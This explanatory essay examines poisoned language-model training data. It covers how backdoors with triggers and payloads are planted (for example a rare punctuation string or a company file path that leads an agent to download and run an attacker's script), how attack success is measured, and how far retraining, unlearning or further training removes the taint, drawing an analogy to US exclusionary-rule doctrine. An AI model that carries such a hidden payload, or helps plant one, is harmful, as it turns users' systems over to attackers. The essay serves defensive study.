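# When a poisoned training set taints a model and when remediation cleanses it

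## What is a poisoned model, and what would count as a clean one?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, applies the term whenever an adversary controls part of that data. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. A developer who discovers the attack after the model is finished, and perhaps already has customers, must decide whether to keep the model, repair it or build another. That decision depends on what "clean" means, and the word has at least three senses.

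### How poison becomes a backdoor

A language model is a network with a very large number of weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights, example by example, so that the probabilities better match the training material.

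*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a huge and varied body of text, which gives it broad knowledge but does not yet make it behave like an assistant. Post-training then makes the model usable, usually through a combination of methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and rewards for good attempts guide changes to its weights.

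Pretraining is far more expensive than post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built small agents from scratch in order to poison them. An agent is a model that acts on a computer, in this case by issuing commands. Pretraining their largest model took four and a half days on sixteen processors, while all of its post-training took about seventeen hours on eight or fewer. At the leading companies pretraining runs for weeks or months, so a developer who finds poison in the pretraining data has a strong motive to look for a remedy that doesn't require starting again.

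The kind of poisoning that makes remedies hard to judge is the backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature. That feature is called the trigger, and the behaviour the attacker wants is called the payload. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used a harmless payload, random gibberish. They added documents to the pretraining data in which gibberish followed a certain phrase, the trigger. A model trained on enough of these documents wrote normal prose until the phrase appeared in its input, and then wrote gibberish.

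Hu and colleagues used a more worrying payload, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Their two triggers were a string of odd punctuation that never appears in ordinary text and any file path that includes a particular company's name. According to NIST's glossary, a trigger must be rare in normal operation, or users would grow suspicious. File paths with that company's name are rare almost everywhere but routine on the company's own machines, where the victim supplies the trigger without any help from the attacker.

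Ordinary quality checks do not detect this poisoning, so a tester has to know or guess what to put in the prompt. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, and the unpoisoned model of the same size averaged 58.3%.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, or ASR. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) gives a typical definition of ASR as the percentage of triggered inputs that produce the malicious response. This definition does not specify what counts as the malicious response or how many times to run the model on each input.

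The number of tries matters because the software normally picks each token at random, in line with the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer now and the payload a minute later. Pass@1 is the share of single answers that contain the payload. Pass@k is more generous to the attacker: a prompt counts as a success if any one of k sampled answers contains it. Suppose every triggered prompt has the same chance p of producing the payload on each try. The chance that it appears at least once in k tries is then

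Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 8% and k = 32, the chance that all 32 answers are harmless is 0.92^32, or about 7%, so pass@32 is about 93%. The same model therefore has an ASR of 8% if each answer is counted separately, or about 93% if a set of 32 counts as a success when any answer in it is harmful.

Hu and colleagues report both counts, so their results show how much the variation among real prompts matters. The table compares the Pass@32 they measured after all post-training with what the formula would give if every prompt fired at the average rate. Model sizes are in billions of weights, and the measured figures are means over three training runs.

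| Model and trigger | Pass@1, measured | Pass@32 if all prompts were alike | Pass@32, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, company path | 50.9% | almost 100% | 92.7% |
| 1.7 billion, company path | 10.9% | 97.5% | 51.9% |
| 0.6 billion, company path | 0.7% | 20% | 13.1% |
| 4 billion, odd punctuation | 1.8% | 44% | 10.5% |

The measured figure falls short in every row. Some prompts fire often and others hardly ever, so many of the extra samples only repeat successes on prompts that already counted. Averaging runs that differed a good deal explains only part of the gap. Even the weakest of the three runs in the top row fired on 37.2% of single answers, which should have put Pass@32 at practically 100%, but none of the three exceeded 96.7%. A tester who wants Pass@k has to draw the samples, because it can't be calculated from the average rate alone.

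Other papers count successes differently. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) takes one answer to each of 100 triggered prompts, using greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely next token. It counts an answer as a success only if it contains a correctly formed command with the right file and destination; a mention in prose does not count. Hu and colleagues used about 1,000 prompts, drew 32 random answers to each, and searched for the payload command anywhere in the text. An ASR of 10% would therefore describe quite different models in the two papers. Greedy decoding can also miss a backdoor. If the payload has an 8% chance on every prompt and some harmless answer is always more likely, the greedy ASR may be zero even though the same model's Pass@32 is 93%.

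The right metric depends on how the model is used. An agent that encounters the trigger all day, across many users, gives the attacker many attempts, and one success may be enough. This is why Hu and colleagues lead with Pass@32. For a single user who will encounter the trigger once, Pass@1 is a better measure of the risk.

### Exposure and residual effect

Exposure means that a model learned from poisoned data, and nothing the developer does later can change that. Residual effect is whatever difference the poisoned data still makes to the model's behaviour or weights. It comes in degrees and may be too small to detect.

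In some experiments, models were trained on poisoned documents but showed no effect that the tests could detect. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents implanted the gibberish backdoor in models of every size they tried, and that 100 did not. In five of their additional runs, Hu and colleagues included 250 of their own poisoned documents in the pretraining data, and after post-training none of those five models produced the payload on any test prompt.

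Each training document moves the weights at least slightly, so the most one can say of a model exposed to poison is that tests found no effect. But two training runs on identical data also produce different models. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023), in *AI Model Disgorgement*, a survey of ways to remove data and its effects from a model, warned that retraining the same model on the same data can change its behaviour enough to disrupt the software built around it. The variation can be large. Hu and colleagues trained three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the company-path trigger, using the same recipe and the same share of poison, and Pass@32 ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. A sensible standard should therefore be based on whether the effect of the poison stands out from the variation that training produces anyway.

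### Three meanings of clean

In the loosest sense, a model is clean if the bad behaviour no longer appears in tests. This is the easiest claim to check, and it may be the one that matters to a user, but it covers only the prompts somebody tried and the model as it stands today. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) pointed out that a repair can bring the attack success rate very low without removing the features behind the backdoor, and that an attacker may use the remaining features to revive it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) supports this worry, concluding from 115 experiments that recognising a trigger and acting on it are separable. A model could therefore stop producing the payload and still recognise the trigger.

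Retrain-equivalence is a more demanding standard, under which a repaired model is clean if it is statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the poisoned data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the prevailing goal of unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. Full retraining without the poisoned data meets the standard trivially. Any other remedy has to be compared with a model that nobody has built, and any proof about the comparison requires an exact definition of "indistinguishable".

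Retrain-equivalence concerns only the poison, so it does not guarantee good behaviour. Suppose the payload is insecure code. A model that learned programming from the web will write some insecure code without any attacker's help, so a developer who removes all the poison and retrains might still find flaws in, say, 3% of answers. The new model is retrain-equivalent but fails a test that demands no insecure code. A fair test would compare its rate of insecure code with that of an unpoisoned model. Hu and colleagues did not have this problem, because their payload was a specific command pointing at a specific address, which their unpoisoned models never produced.

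On the strictest meaning, a model is clean only if no poisoned material lies anywhere in its provenance, the documented origin of its data, starting weights, code and teacher models. Behaviour is irrelevant here. The model that saw 100 ineffective documents is tainted, even if no test could ever tell it from an unexposed one. (US law on illegally obtained evidence starts from a similar position and then makes exceptions.)

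Experimental evidence supports going back as far as the teacher models. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French after a female name. The student trained only on number sequences that the teacher had generated, 90,000 of them in one set-up and 4.5 million in another. The sequences contained no names and no French, but the student still acquired part of the rule. Anyone who searched that training set for the trigger or the payload would have found neither, and only the record of where the numbers came from would have given them a reason for suspicion.

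Achille and colleagues distinguish two kinds of assurance that fit these last two meanings: categorical assurance that the data did not affect the model, and probabilistic assurance that any effect it had is close to zero. A complete provenance record can support the first and statistical retrain-equivalence the second, but a behavioural test alone supports neither.

A model can be clean in one of the three senses but not in another, so they cannot be ranked with each containing the one below. A model with clean provenance is automatically retrain-equivalent, because there was no poisoned data to leave out, but it can still fail a behavioural test, as the insecure code example shows. A model can also pass every test anyone has thought of while its weights still carry a backdoor.

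### A running case

The following case is invented, but its proportions come from Hu and colleagues' experiments. A developer pretrains a model on 100 billion tokens of web text, post-trains it on data from trusted sources and releases it. Months later, the developer learns that an attacker planted about 500,000 documents in the pretraining text. At around 200 tokens each, they total 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the text. The developer builds a filter that identifies 99% of them, but about 5,000 documents, or 0.001% of the tokens, remain unidentified.

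The developer now has three candidates for a "clean" model. One is the current model, which was trained on all 500,000 documents. Testing is the only quick way to find out whether it misbehaves.

A repaired model would start from the same weights and go through more training, or through unlearning aimed at the 495,000 documents that the filter found. It might pass tests, and perhaps be retrain-equivalent, but it cannot have clean provenance, because every poisoned document stays in its training history however well the repair works.

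A retrained model would start from fresh weights and train on the filtered text. It needs no proof of retrain-equivalence for the 495,000 documents, because it is the retrained model. But it would still train on the other 5,000, which makes it a new exposed model with a smaller dose. None of the three candidates can therefore have clean provenance, and a developer who insists on it needs a training set in which it can vouch for every document.

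The 5,000 documents that slipped through may also be hard to test for. The developer can read the trigger and the payload off the documents it has found and test for those, but the ones it missed are not a random sample of the poison. The filter may have missed them because the attacker worded them differently or gave them a different trigger, in which case the developer would be testing for the wrong thing. The developer also can't be sure of the 99%, because that figure is based on the poison it already knows about. And 5,000 documents may be enough to matter. In a single run on 100 billion tokens, with only 2,500 poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues' largest agent produced the payload at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of triggered prompts.

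## How does the law decide that a taint is gone, and does its reasoning fit a model?

All three models that the developer in the running case could release have poison somewhere in their history. American criminal courts have worked on a similar problem for about a century. When police break the law to get evidence, nothing can later change how they got it, yet judges do not throw out everything that follows from the breach. They recognise three exceptions, each with its own test, that let the prosecution use evidence despite its history. Writers on copyright and data protection have already applied this reasoning to models trained on material that a company had no right to use, but researchers who study backdoors do not seem to have applied it to them. It is only an analogy, and these cases do not govern what a developer may do with a poisoned model.

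### The poisonous tree

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Originally, people whose rights were violated could sue the officer for trespass, as the US Supreme Court recounts in *Utah v. Strieff* (2016). In the twentieth century the main remedy became the exclusionary rule, under which courts often bar prosecutors from using unlawfully seized evidence at trial.

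The rule would be easy to evade if it covered only the things the police seized. In *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), the Supreme Court stopped the government from using a subpoena to get documents it had learned of through an unlawful search. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the government could not use such knowledge at all, but that the facts did not become "sacred and inaccessible", and the government could prove them like any others if it learned them from an independent source. *Nardone v. United States* (1939), a wiretapping case, is the usual citation for the phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree", meaning evidence that derives from an illegality. It added a second limit, that the connection between the illegality and the evidence may become "so attenuated as to dissipate the taint".

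*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) shows both the rule and its limits. Early one morning in 1959, six or seven federal narcotics agents broke into a San Francisco laundry without a warrant, followed its owner, James Wah Toy, into the bedroom where his wife and child were sleeping, and handcuffed him. Toy said he sold no drugs but knew a man called Johnny who had some. The agents went to the house of Johnny Yee, who handed over almost an ounce of heroin. Yee and Toy led them to Wong Sun, whom the agents also arrested without good cause. After a court hearing, the authorities released Wong Sun on his promise to return, and some days later he came back voluntarily and confessed.

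The Supreme Court excluded what Toy had said in the bedroom. It also excluded the heroin as evidence against Toy, since the prosecutor had admitted that the agents would not have found it without his help. It allowed Wong Sun's confession, because his release and voluntary return had sufficiently weakened the confession's link to his arrest. It also allowed the heroin as evidence against Wong Sun, because the agents had not violated his rights to get it.

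The Court said a judge has to decide whether the police got the evidence by exploiting their illegal acts or by means "sufficiently distinguishable to be purged of the primary taint". It refused to treat evidence as tainted merely because the police would not have found it but for those acts. Such a but-for rule would be even stricter for models than for evidence. Every training document changes the weights a little, so the rule would treat every model exposed to poison as tainted, even if the poison had no detectable effect.

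### Independent source and retraining

In *Segura v. United States* (1984), New York drug agents arrested Andres Segura in the lobby of his building, took him up to his apartment and walked in without a warrant. In a bedroom they saw a scale, jars of lactose and many small cellophane bags, a drug dealer's equipment. Two agents stayed behind for about 19 hours until a warrant arrived. Agents then searched the apartment and found almost three pounds of cocaine and more than $50,000 in cash.

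The lower courts suppressed the equipment the agents saw on entering, and the government did not contest that ruling in the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court allowed the cocaine and the cash because the agents had known all the facts supporting the warrant before they entered. The trial judge had wanted to exclude the cocaine too, because Segura's companion might have had it removed if the agents had not been in the apartment. That argument failed on appeal. To establish an independent source, the prosecution has to show that its actual route to the evidence was lawful and separate, but not that events would otherwise have unfolded in the same way.

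*Murray v. United States* (1988) raised a harder problem, because the agents had already seen what they later seized. They forced their way into a warehouse in South Boston, saw bales wrapped in burlap, left without touching them and applied for a warrant without mentioning the entry. About eight hours after the break-in, they returned with the warrant and seized 270 bales of marijuana. The Court held that the bales could still have an independent source, unless what the agents saw during the illegal entry prompted them to seek the warrant, or they gave the magistrate information from that entry that affected the decision to issue it. The trial judge had found that the application left out the entry, but had not explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant if they had never entered, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

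The government bears the burden of proof, which Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, described as much more onerous than the usual burden of justifying a warrant. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought it too light, because the same team had carried out both searches, nobody had taken any step towards a warrant before the break-in, and the only evidence of the agents' intentions was their own testimony. He thought the clearest independent source was a separate investigation, shielded from anything the illegal search had found. Scalia replied that trial judges were free to disbelieve officers whose account was implausible.

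The matching remedy for a model is to retrain from clean sources. The question about the agents' motive hardly matters here, because finding the poison is normally what prompts a developer to retrain, and a motive does not carry a trigger into the new weights. The question about the magistrate applies much better. A retrained model, like a warrant based on the information in its application, is only as independent as what goes into it. For the model, that includes its starting weights, its training text and any examples that another model wrote or graded. If the developer uses the old model to produce training examples for the new one, the new model no longer has an independent source. Those examples can look harmless, as in the experiment where a student learned part of its teacher's French-answering rule from number sequences.

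Marshall's worry about the same team also applies to models. If the developer rebuilds the training set with the same web crawler and filter, whatever got past them before may get past them again. To come close to his shielded investigation, the developer would need data from a different origin and records made at the time to prove it.

The bales stayed where they were, and a second, lawful seizure could make them admissible. The Court dismissed the objection that police cannot cleanly seize something they already hold, saying the doctrine did not rest on "such metaphysical analysis". Machine learning has no counterpart to the second seizure, because obtaining the same weights in a new way does not remove the poison. A company that deletes a poisoned model and then buys an identical copy from a reputable supplier still has a poisoned model. Retraining works only because it produces different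 weights, and it leaves the old ones unchanged.

### Inevitable discovery and proof of no difference

*Nix v. Williams* (1984) arose from the murder of Pamela Powers, a ten-year-old who disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, on Christmas Eve 1968. Robert Williams surrendered to police in Davenport, and the officers who were to drive him back to Des Moines agreed not to question him on the way. During the drive one of them, a detective, spoke to him about the coming snow and the parents' wish to give their daughter a Christian burial. Williams then led the officers to her body. In 1977 the Supreme Court ruled that the detective's appeal had violated Williams's right to a lawyer. At a second trial the prosecution left out what Williams had said and done in the car, but used the condition of the body and medical tests as evidence.

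It could do so because a search was already under way. Two hundred volunteers had been working westward along the highway, and officers stopped them at three in the afternoon, when it seemed that Williams might cooperate. One team was then two and a half miles from the body. The organiser testified that he had divided the highway maps of two counties into squares and assigned teams to them, that he had a map of the next county ready, and that he would have continued in the same way. According to testimony at the hearing, the volunteers would have needed another three to five hours to find the body. They had been told to check culverts, and the body lay beside one. It was also so cold that a few hours' delay would not have changed the body's condition.

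The Court held that the prosecution may use evidence if it proves by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that lawful means would have uncovered it anyway. The prosecution doesn't have to show that the police acted in good faith. Chief Justice Warren Burger explained that the police should be in the "same, not a worse, position" as if they had done nothing wrong, so they should neither profit from the violation nor lose evidence they would have had without it.

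The justices disagreed about how much proof such a claim needs. The majority found the ordinary standard sufficient because the claim rested on "demonstrated historical facts capable of ready verification or impeachment", such as the maps, the instructions and the position of the teams. Justice William Brennan, joined by Marshall, accepted the exception but wanted clear and convincing evidence, because inevitable discovery, unlike an independent source, depends on a finding about something that did not happen. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted the lower standard and stressed that the prosecution had to resolve the uncertainty or lose the evidence, since the violation had created that uncertainty.

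The matching claim about a model is that the poison made no difference. Burger's formula is very close to retrain-equivalence, since both compare the actual outcome with the one that would have followed without the wrong, and both rule out a difference in either direction. Suppose a repair removes a backdoor but also weakens much of the model's ability to write code. A model trained without the poison would have that ability, so the repaired model is not retrain-equivalent, even though it is safer than it was before the repair. In Burger's terms, it is in a worse position than if the attack had never happened.

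The comparison is harder to make for a model than for a search. If the volunteers had repeated the search from the start, they would have found the same body in the same ditch. Training runs vary, so the developer has to compare the exposed model with the whole range of models that could have resulted without the poisoned data.

The search in Iowa was also real and partly complete. A developer who argues that clean training would have given an equivalent model can rarely point to anything similar, unless it was already training a second model without the poisoned documents. Its claim is usually the kind of hypothetical for which Brennan wanted stronger proof. The developer could settle the matter by training the clean model, but it could then release that model and would hardly need the argument. The majority in *Murray* made a similar point when it called inevitable discovery an extrapolation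 from the independent source rule.

A preponderance of the evidence is also a low standard for a security claim. Suppose a developer clears a hundred exposed models, each on evidence that the poison was 51% likely to have made no difference. If those probabilities are right, about 49 of the models are still affected. A court can accept that error rate because the evidence is usually sound, so a mistake usually means that a jury sees something true that it should not have seen. A developer who makes the corresponding mistake may release a model with a working backdoor.

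### Attenuation and later training

The third exception, attenuation, comes closest to developers' usual hope that enough further training will wear the poison away. The leading case is *Brown v. Illinois* (1975). Two Chicago detectives investigating a murder broke into Richard Brown's apartment, searched it, and arrested him at gunpoint when he came home. They had neither a warrant nor probable cause, which is adequate grounds to believe that he had committed the crime. At the police station they read him the *Miranda* warnings, which tell suspects that they may remain silent and have a lawyer. Brown made an incriminating statement less than two hours after the arrest, and another during the night.

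The Illinois Supreme Court held that the warnings had broken the link between the arrest and the statements. The US Supreme Court reversed. The warnings protect people against being forced to incriminate themselves, but not against unlawful arrest. The Court reasoned that if the warnings were a "cure-all", police could arrest anyone, read out the warnings and use whatever the person said. No single fact decides the matter, so judges must weigh the time between the illegality and the evidence, any intervening circumstances, and above all the purpose and flagrancy of the misconduct. The prosecution carries the burden of proof.

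Forty-one years later, in *Strieff*, the Court applied the same factors and reached the opposite result. A Utah detective stopped Edward Strieff because he had just left a house where the detective suspected drug dealing. The state conceded that the detective had too little reason for the stop. A routine check then showed that Strieff had an outstanding arrest warrant for a traffic violation. The detective arrested him on it, searched him and found methamphetamine.

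Only minutes had passed, which counted in favour of excluding the drugs. But the warrant was valid, was older than the investigation and had nothing to do with the stop, and once the detective knew of it he was obliged to make the arrest. The majority also considered him negligent at most, and on balance it admitted the evidence. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Strieff*, denied that the warrant was an intervening circumstance. Utah's database listed more than 180,000 warrants for minor offences, so an officer who stops someone and runs a check can expect to find one fairly often. In her view the check was part of the illegal search for evidence, and its predictable result did not interrupt that search.

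For a model, the remedies of later training and repair correspond to attenuation. Time is the amount of training since the last poisoned example. An intervening circumstance would be an event that acts on the backdoor itself, such as unlearning aimed at the documents the developer's filter found. Flagrancy corresponds to the attacker's purpose and skill, though it matters for a different reason, explained below.

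Ordinary post-training looks much like the *Miranda* warnings. Developers carry it out on every model as a standard step, for reasons unrelated to backdoors. It may weaken a backdoor as a side effect, just as the warnings may help a suspect make a free choice after an unlawful arrest. But a developer cannot treat it as a cure merely because it came after the backdoor. The company-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agents survived all of their ordinary post-training.

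The Court's worry about incentives applies as well. If post-training automatically counted as cleansing, developers would have less reason to check their pretraining data.

Sotomayor's objection is stronger for models than it was in *Strieff*. Attackers know that developers post-train their models and can design the poison to survive that training. Post-training that the attacker has planned for is weak evidence that the causal chain from the poison to the model's behavior is broken, and a developer who relies on it should be able to show its effect on the backdoor in question.

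### Where the comparison fails

The two kinds of decision differ most in their purpose. Courts exclude evidence to remove the motive for breaking the law. In *Brown*, the Court quoted an earlier ruling that the rule is "calculated to prevent, not to repair". The evidence itself is often reliable. The majority in *Nix* pointed out that nothing the detective said in the car made the body, the clothing or the autopsy less trustworthy. With a poisoned model, trustworthiness is the whole issue, because a developer discards the model for what it may still do. If the poison had no effect, that reason for discarding it no longer applies.

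Throwing away harmless models would not deter attackers either, and it could help them. In 1926 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, complained that exclusion would let "the pettiest peace officer" confer immunity on a criminal through a blunder. A strict provenance rule would give even a minor attacker a similar power. An attacker could publish a hundred documents too weak to implant anything, announce having done so, and force the developer to scrap a model that had taken months to train. The deterrence argument behind the legal rule doesn't support requiring clean provenance, though a company may have other reasons to require it, such as a promise to a customer or doubts about its own tests.

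Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, so the same causal link can lead to different rulings. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote separately in *Brown*, said that the taint ends when deterrence no longer justifies excluding the evidence. He would therefore have required much stronger signs of attenuation after a flagrant violation than after a technical one made in good faith. A model's weights do not depend on motive in this way, so identical documents in identical training runs pose the same risk whether a careless contractor or a determined criminal put them there.

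An attacker's motive is useful to a developer only as a clue to what may remain in the model. An attacker who worked hard to plant one backdoor is more likely to have planted others, or to have made the known one hard to remove, so evidence of skill and purpose should lead the developer to test more widely.

Attenuation also fits a model poorly because a weakened backdoor can still do harm. Evidence that courts admit under this exception still derives from the illegality. Without the stop, the detective would not have found the drugs in Strieff's pocket that day. The courts accept the remaining connection because it does no further harm, since the history of the drugs cannot change them after the judge has ruled. In a model, by contrast, suppose later training reduces the chance that a triggered prompt produces the payload to one in a thousand. If an agent meets the trigger a thousand times,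 and the chance is the same each time, the probability that the attack succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Further training by a customer might also raise the rate again, whereas a properly admitted confession does not become more coerced with time.

How weak a backdoor must be before it counts as gone therefore depends on how often its trigger will appear and what its payload does. A one-in-a-thousand chance of gibberish may be tolerable in a chatbot, but the same chance of running an attacker's script on a company's servers is probably not.

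Inevitable discovery raises a different problem, because a poisoned document usually teaches more than the attacker's rule. In the running case, the 500,000 planted documents are mostly ordinary prose, and the model learned a little grammar and a few facts from them. It would almost certainly have learned the same things lawfully from the other 99.9% of the text, so the exception can excuse those skills. It cannot excuse the backdoor, because nothing in ordinary text connects a particular string of punctuation with a command to download a script from one attacker's server, and clean training would almost certainly not have taught the model that connection.

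The exception might go further in two situations. If the dose was too small to implant the rule, there is no backdoor, and the developer can argue that the poison as a whole changed nothing that matters. In *Nix* the Court compared inevitable discovery with the harmless-error rule, under which courts do not overturn convictions for small mistakes that are unlikely to have changed the result. A failed poisoning is reasonably comparable to such a mistake. The exception can also cover part of a payload such as insecure code, some of which clean training would have produced anyway. Only the excess on triggered prompts then counts as the poison's effect.

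Even where the distinction between a model's skills and its backdoor is clear in principle, a developer can't act on it as a judge would. Evidence comes in separate items, so a ruling was enough in *Segura* to exclude the scale and the plastic bags and admit the cocaine. A model's skills and its backdoor are both in the weights, and training may spread them over many of the same weights. The developer has to change the weights and then show that the change removed the backdoor and preserved the skills.

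Legal taint also depends on who is objecting. In *Wong Sun*, the same heroin was inadmissible against Toy but admissible against Wong Sun. A backdoor is in the model's weights and is the same for every user, although the danger varies with how likely a user is to supply the trigger. With the company-path trigger, another user can become more likely to supply it by starting to work with that company's files, so a finding that the model is safe for one customer doesn't transfer to the next.

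Finally, a developer who must clear a model of taint is in a different moral position from the state in a criminal case. In the criminal cases the police committed the wrong and the prosecution wants to use the result, so it seems fair that the state should bear the burden and the risk of doubt. Stevens gave this reason. The developer of a poisoned model is usually the victim. It may have been careless about its data, but it did not plant the documents, and it would be perverse to make it prove its model clean as a punishment for the attack. Any case for putting the burden on the developer needs another basis, most obviously a practical one. The developer has the training records, the weights and the means to run experiments, and the people a mistake would harm generally have none of these.

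### Three claims that need different proof

Despite these failures, the legal scheme helps clarify what someone means by calling a model clean after an attack. "We retrained it" corresponds to independent source, "the poison never took" to inevitable discovery, and "we trained it out" to attenuation. These are different claims, and evidence for one may be useless for another. The table shows what each would need for a model.

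| Legal exception | Claim about the model | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source | Nothing in this model comes from the poison | Records of all data, starting weights and teacher models | One inherited component with an unknown or poisoned origin |
| Inevitable discovery | Training without the poison would have given an equivalent model | Comparison with models trained without it, or a proof that covers the actual training method | A difference larger than the usual variation between training runs |
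| Attenuation | Some effect may remain, but it is too weak to matter in this use | Measured success rates, including after further training, for triggers the attacker may have used | A trigger that still works often enough to do harm |

Missing records defeat a claim of independent source, even if the model behaves perfectly. They do little damage to a claim of attenuation, which rests on tests of the model as it is now. But an attacker designs a backdoor to pass such tests, a problem courts rarely face, since nobody designed the heroin or the bales to look innocent to a judge. A clean test result is therefore weak evidence unless the tests covered the triggers the attacker is likely to have chosen.

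Whoever has the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and for models, who has that burden matters more than the exact standard of proof. Suppose nobody can afford to train a comparison model. A developer who must show that the poison made no difference will fail. But if a customer must show that a difference remains, the customer will fail and the model will be treated as clean.

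In the running case, the developer can't claim an independent source for the current model or the repaired one. It would have to argue that the poison never took effect in the current model, and that the repair removed the effect from the repaired model or left too little to matter. For the retrained model, the developer can claim an independent source with respect to the 495,000 documents its filter removed, provided nothing from the old model went into the new one. But it has to argue that the 5,000 remaining documents were too few to change anything important, and a provenance record can't establish that.

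## How much poisoned data does it take to change a model?

The largest experiment so far suggests that the poisoned share of the training data is the wrong thing to measure. Earlier pretraining experiments measured the dose this way, assuming that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. In the running case, the developer who retrains on filtered text would like to use the same measure to argue that the 5,000 poisoned documents still in it are too few to matter, because they make up only 0.001% of the tokens.

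### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly and colleagues pretrained models of four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

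Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test for the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are and is very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

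The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. The attack worked equally well even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20. The result was much the same when the researchers kept the model size fixed and changed only the amount of clean text. Without that test, a real effect of dilution could have been hidden, because larger models may learn from fewer examples.

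They found the same pattern with a different payload, a switch from English to German, and at a different stage, fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an ASR above 80%, whether the training set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers fitted a curve to these runs:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the number of training examples and β is how many of them are poisoned. As β grows, the exponent 0.9^β shrinks towards zero and the ASR approaches 100%. The size of the dataset has little influence. On this curve, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the β needed for any given ASR by only about five. Other formulas would fit the same points, as the researchers warn, so the curve is no guide to datasets far larger than the ones they tried.

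The required number of poisoned examples stays nearly constant as the amount of clean data changes, but it varied a good deal with other settings. When the researchers lowered GPT-3.5's learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, from the highest value they tried to the lowest, the number needed for an 80% attack success rate rose from 20 to 90. The poison was also less efficient when it was packed densely into a few batches, the groups of examples processed between weight updates. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, 20 poisoned examples were enough at the start of training but not at the end, a difference they could not fully explain.

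### What clean training did afterwards

Souly and colleagues also studied how further training on clean data affects a backdoor. They started with a half-pretrained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it separately on three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches until the German backdoor worked almost every time. Then they trained on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, and at a different pace for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement could have ranked them in the wrong order.

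In another run, the researchers inserted five fully poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's 143,000-batch pretraining schedule, then finished training on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German on phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but this soon became rare. Those false alarms might have revealed the backdoor to a tester who didn't know the trigger, so clean training made it harder to detect in this respect, even though it made the model somewhat safer.

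Fine-tuning gave a more hopeful result. When about 100,000 clean examples followed the poison, Llama's ASR fell to nearly zero. Examples that directly contradicted the payload worked faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought GPT-3.5's ASR below 30%, and a similar treatment brought Pythia's close to zero. However, these examples targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted. Safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests, so it may contradict a backdoor that makes a model comply with them, but it need not contradict a planted rule about file paths.

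### Why a count is more worrying than a share

Suppose a developer's corpus grows from 100 billion tokens to 10 trillion. If an attack needed 0.1% of the tokens, the attacker would have to place 50 million documents of 200 tokens each, up from 500,000, so the size of the corpus would be a defence. If an attack needs a few hundred documents regardless of corpus size, growth gives no protection and even helps the attacker, because a larger corpus draws on more pages where someone could plant them.

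A purity standard stated as a percentage also allows more poisoned documents as the corpus grows. A limit of 0.001% poisoned tokens would allow 5,000 of these documents in the smaller corpus and 500,000 in the larger one.

Dilution probably does so little because clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. A billion more tokens about cooking or football don't show the model the trigger followed by something harmless, so they do little to correct the rule it learned. This would also explain why a few contradicting examples achieved more than a large amount of unrelated text.

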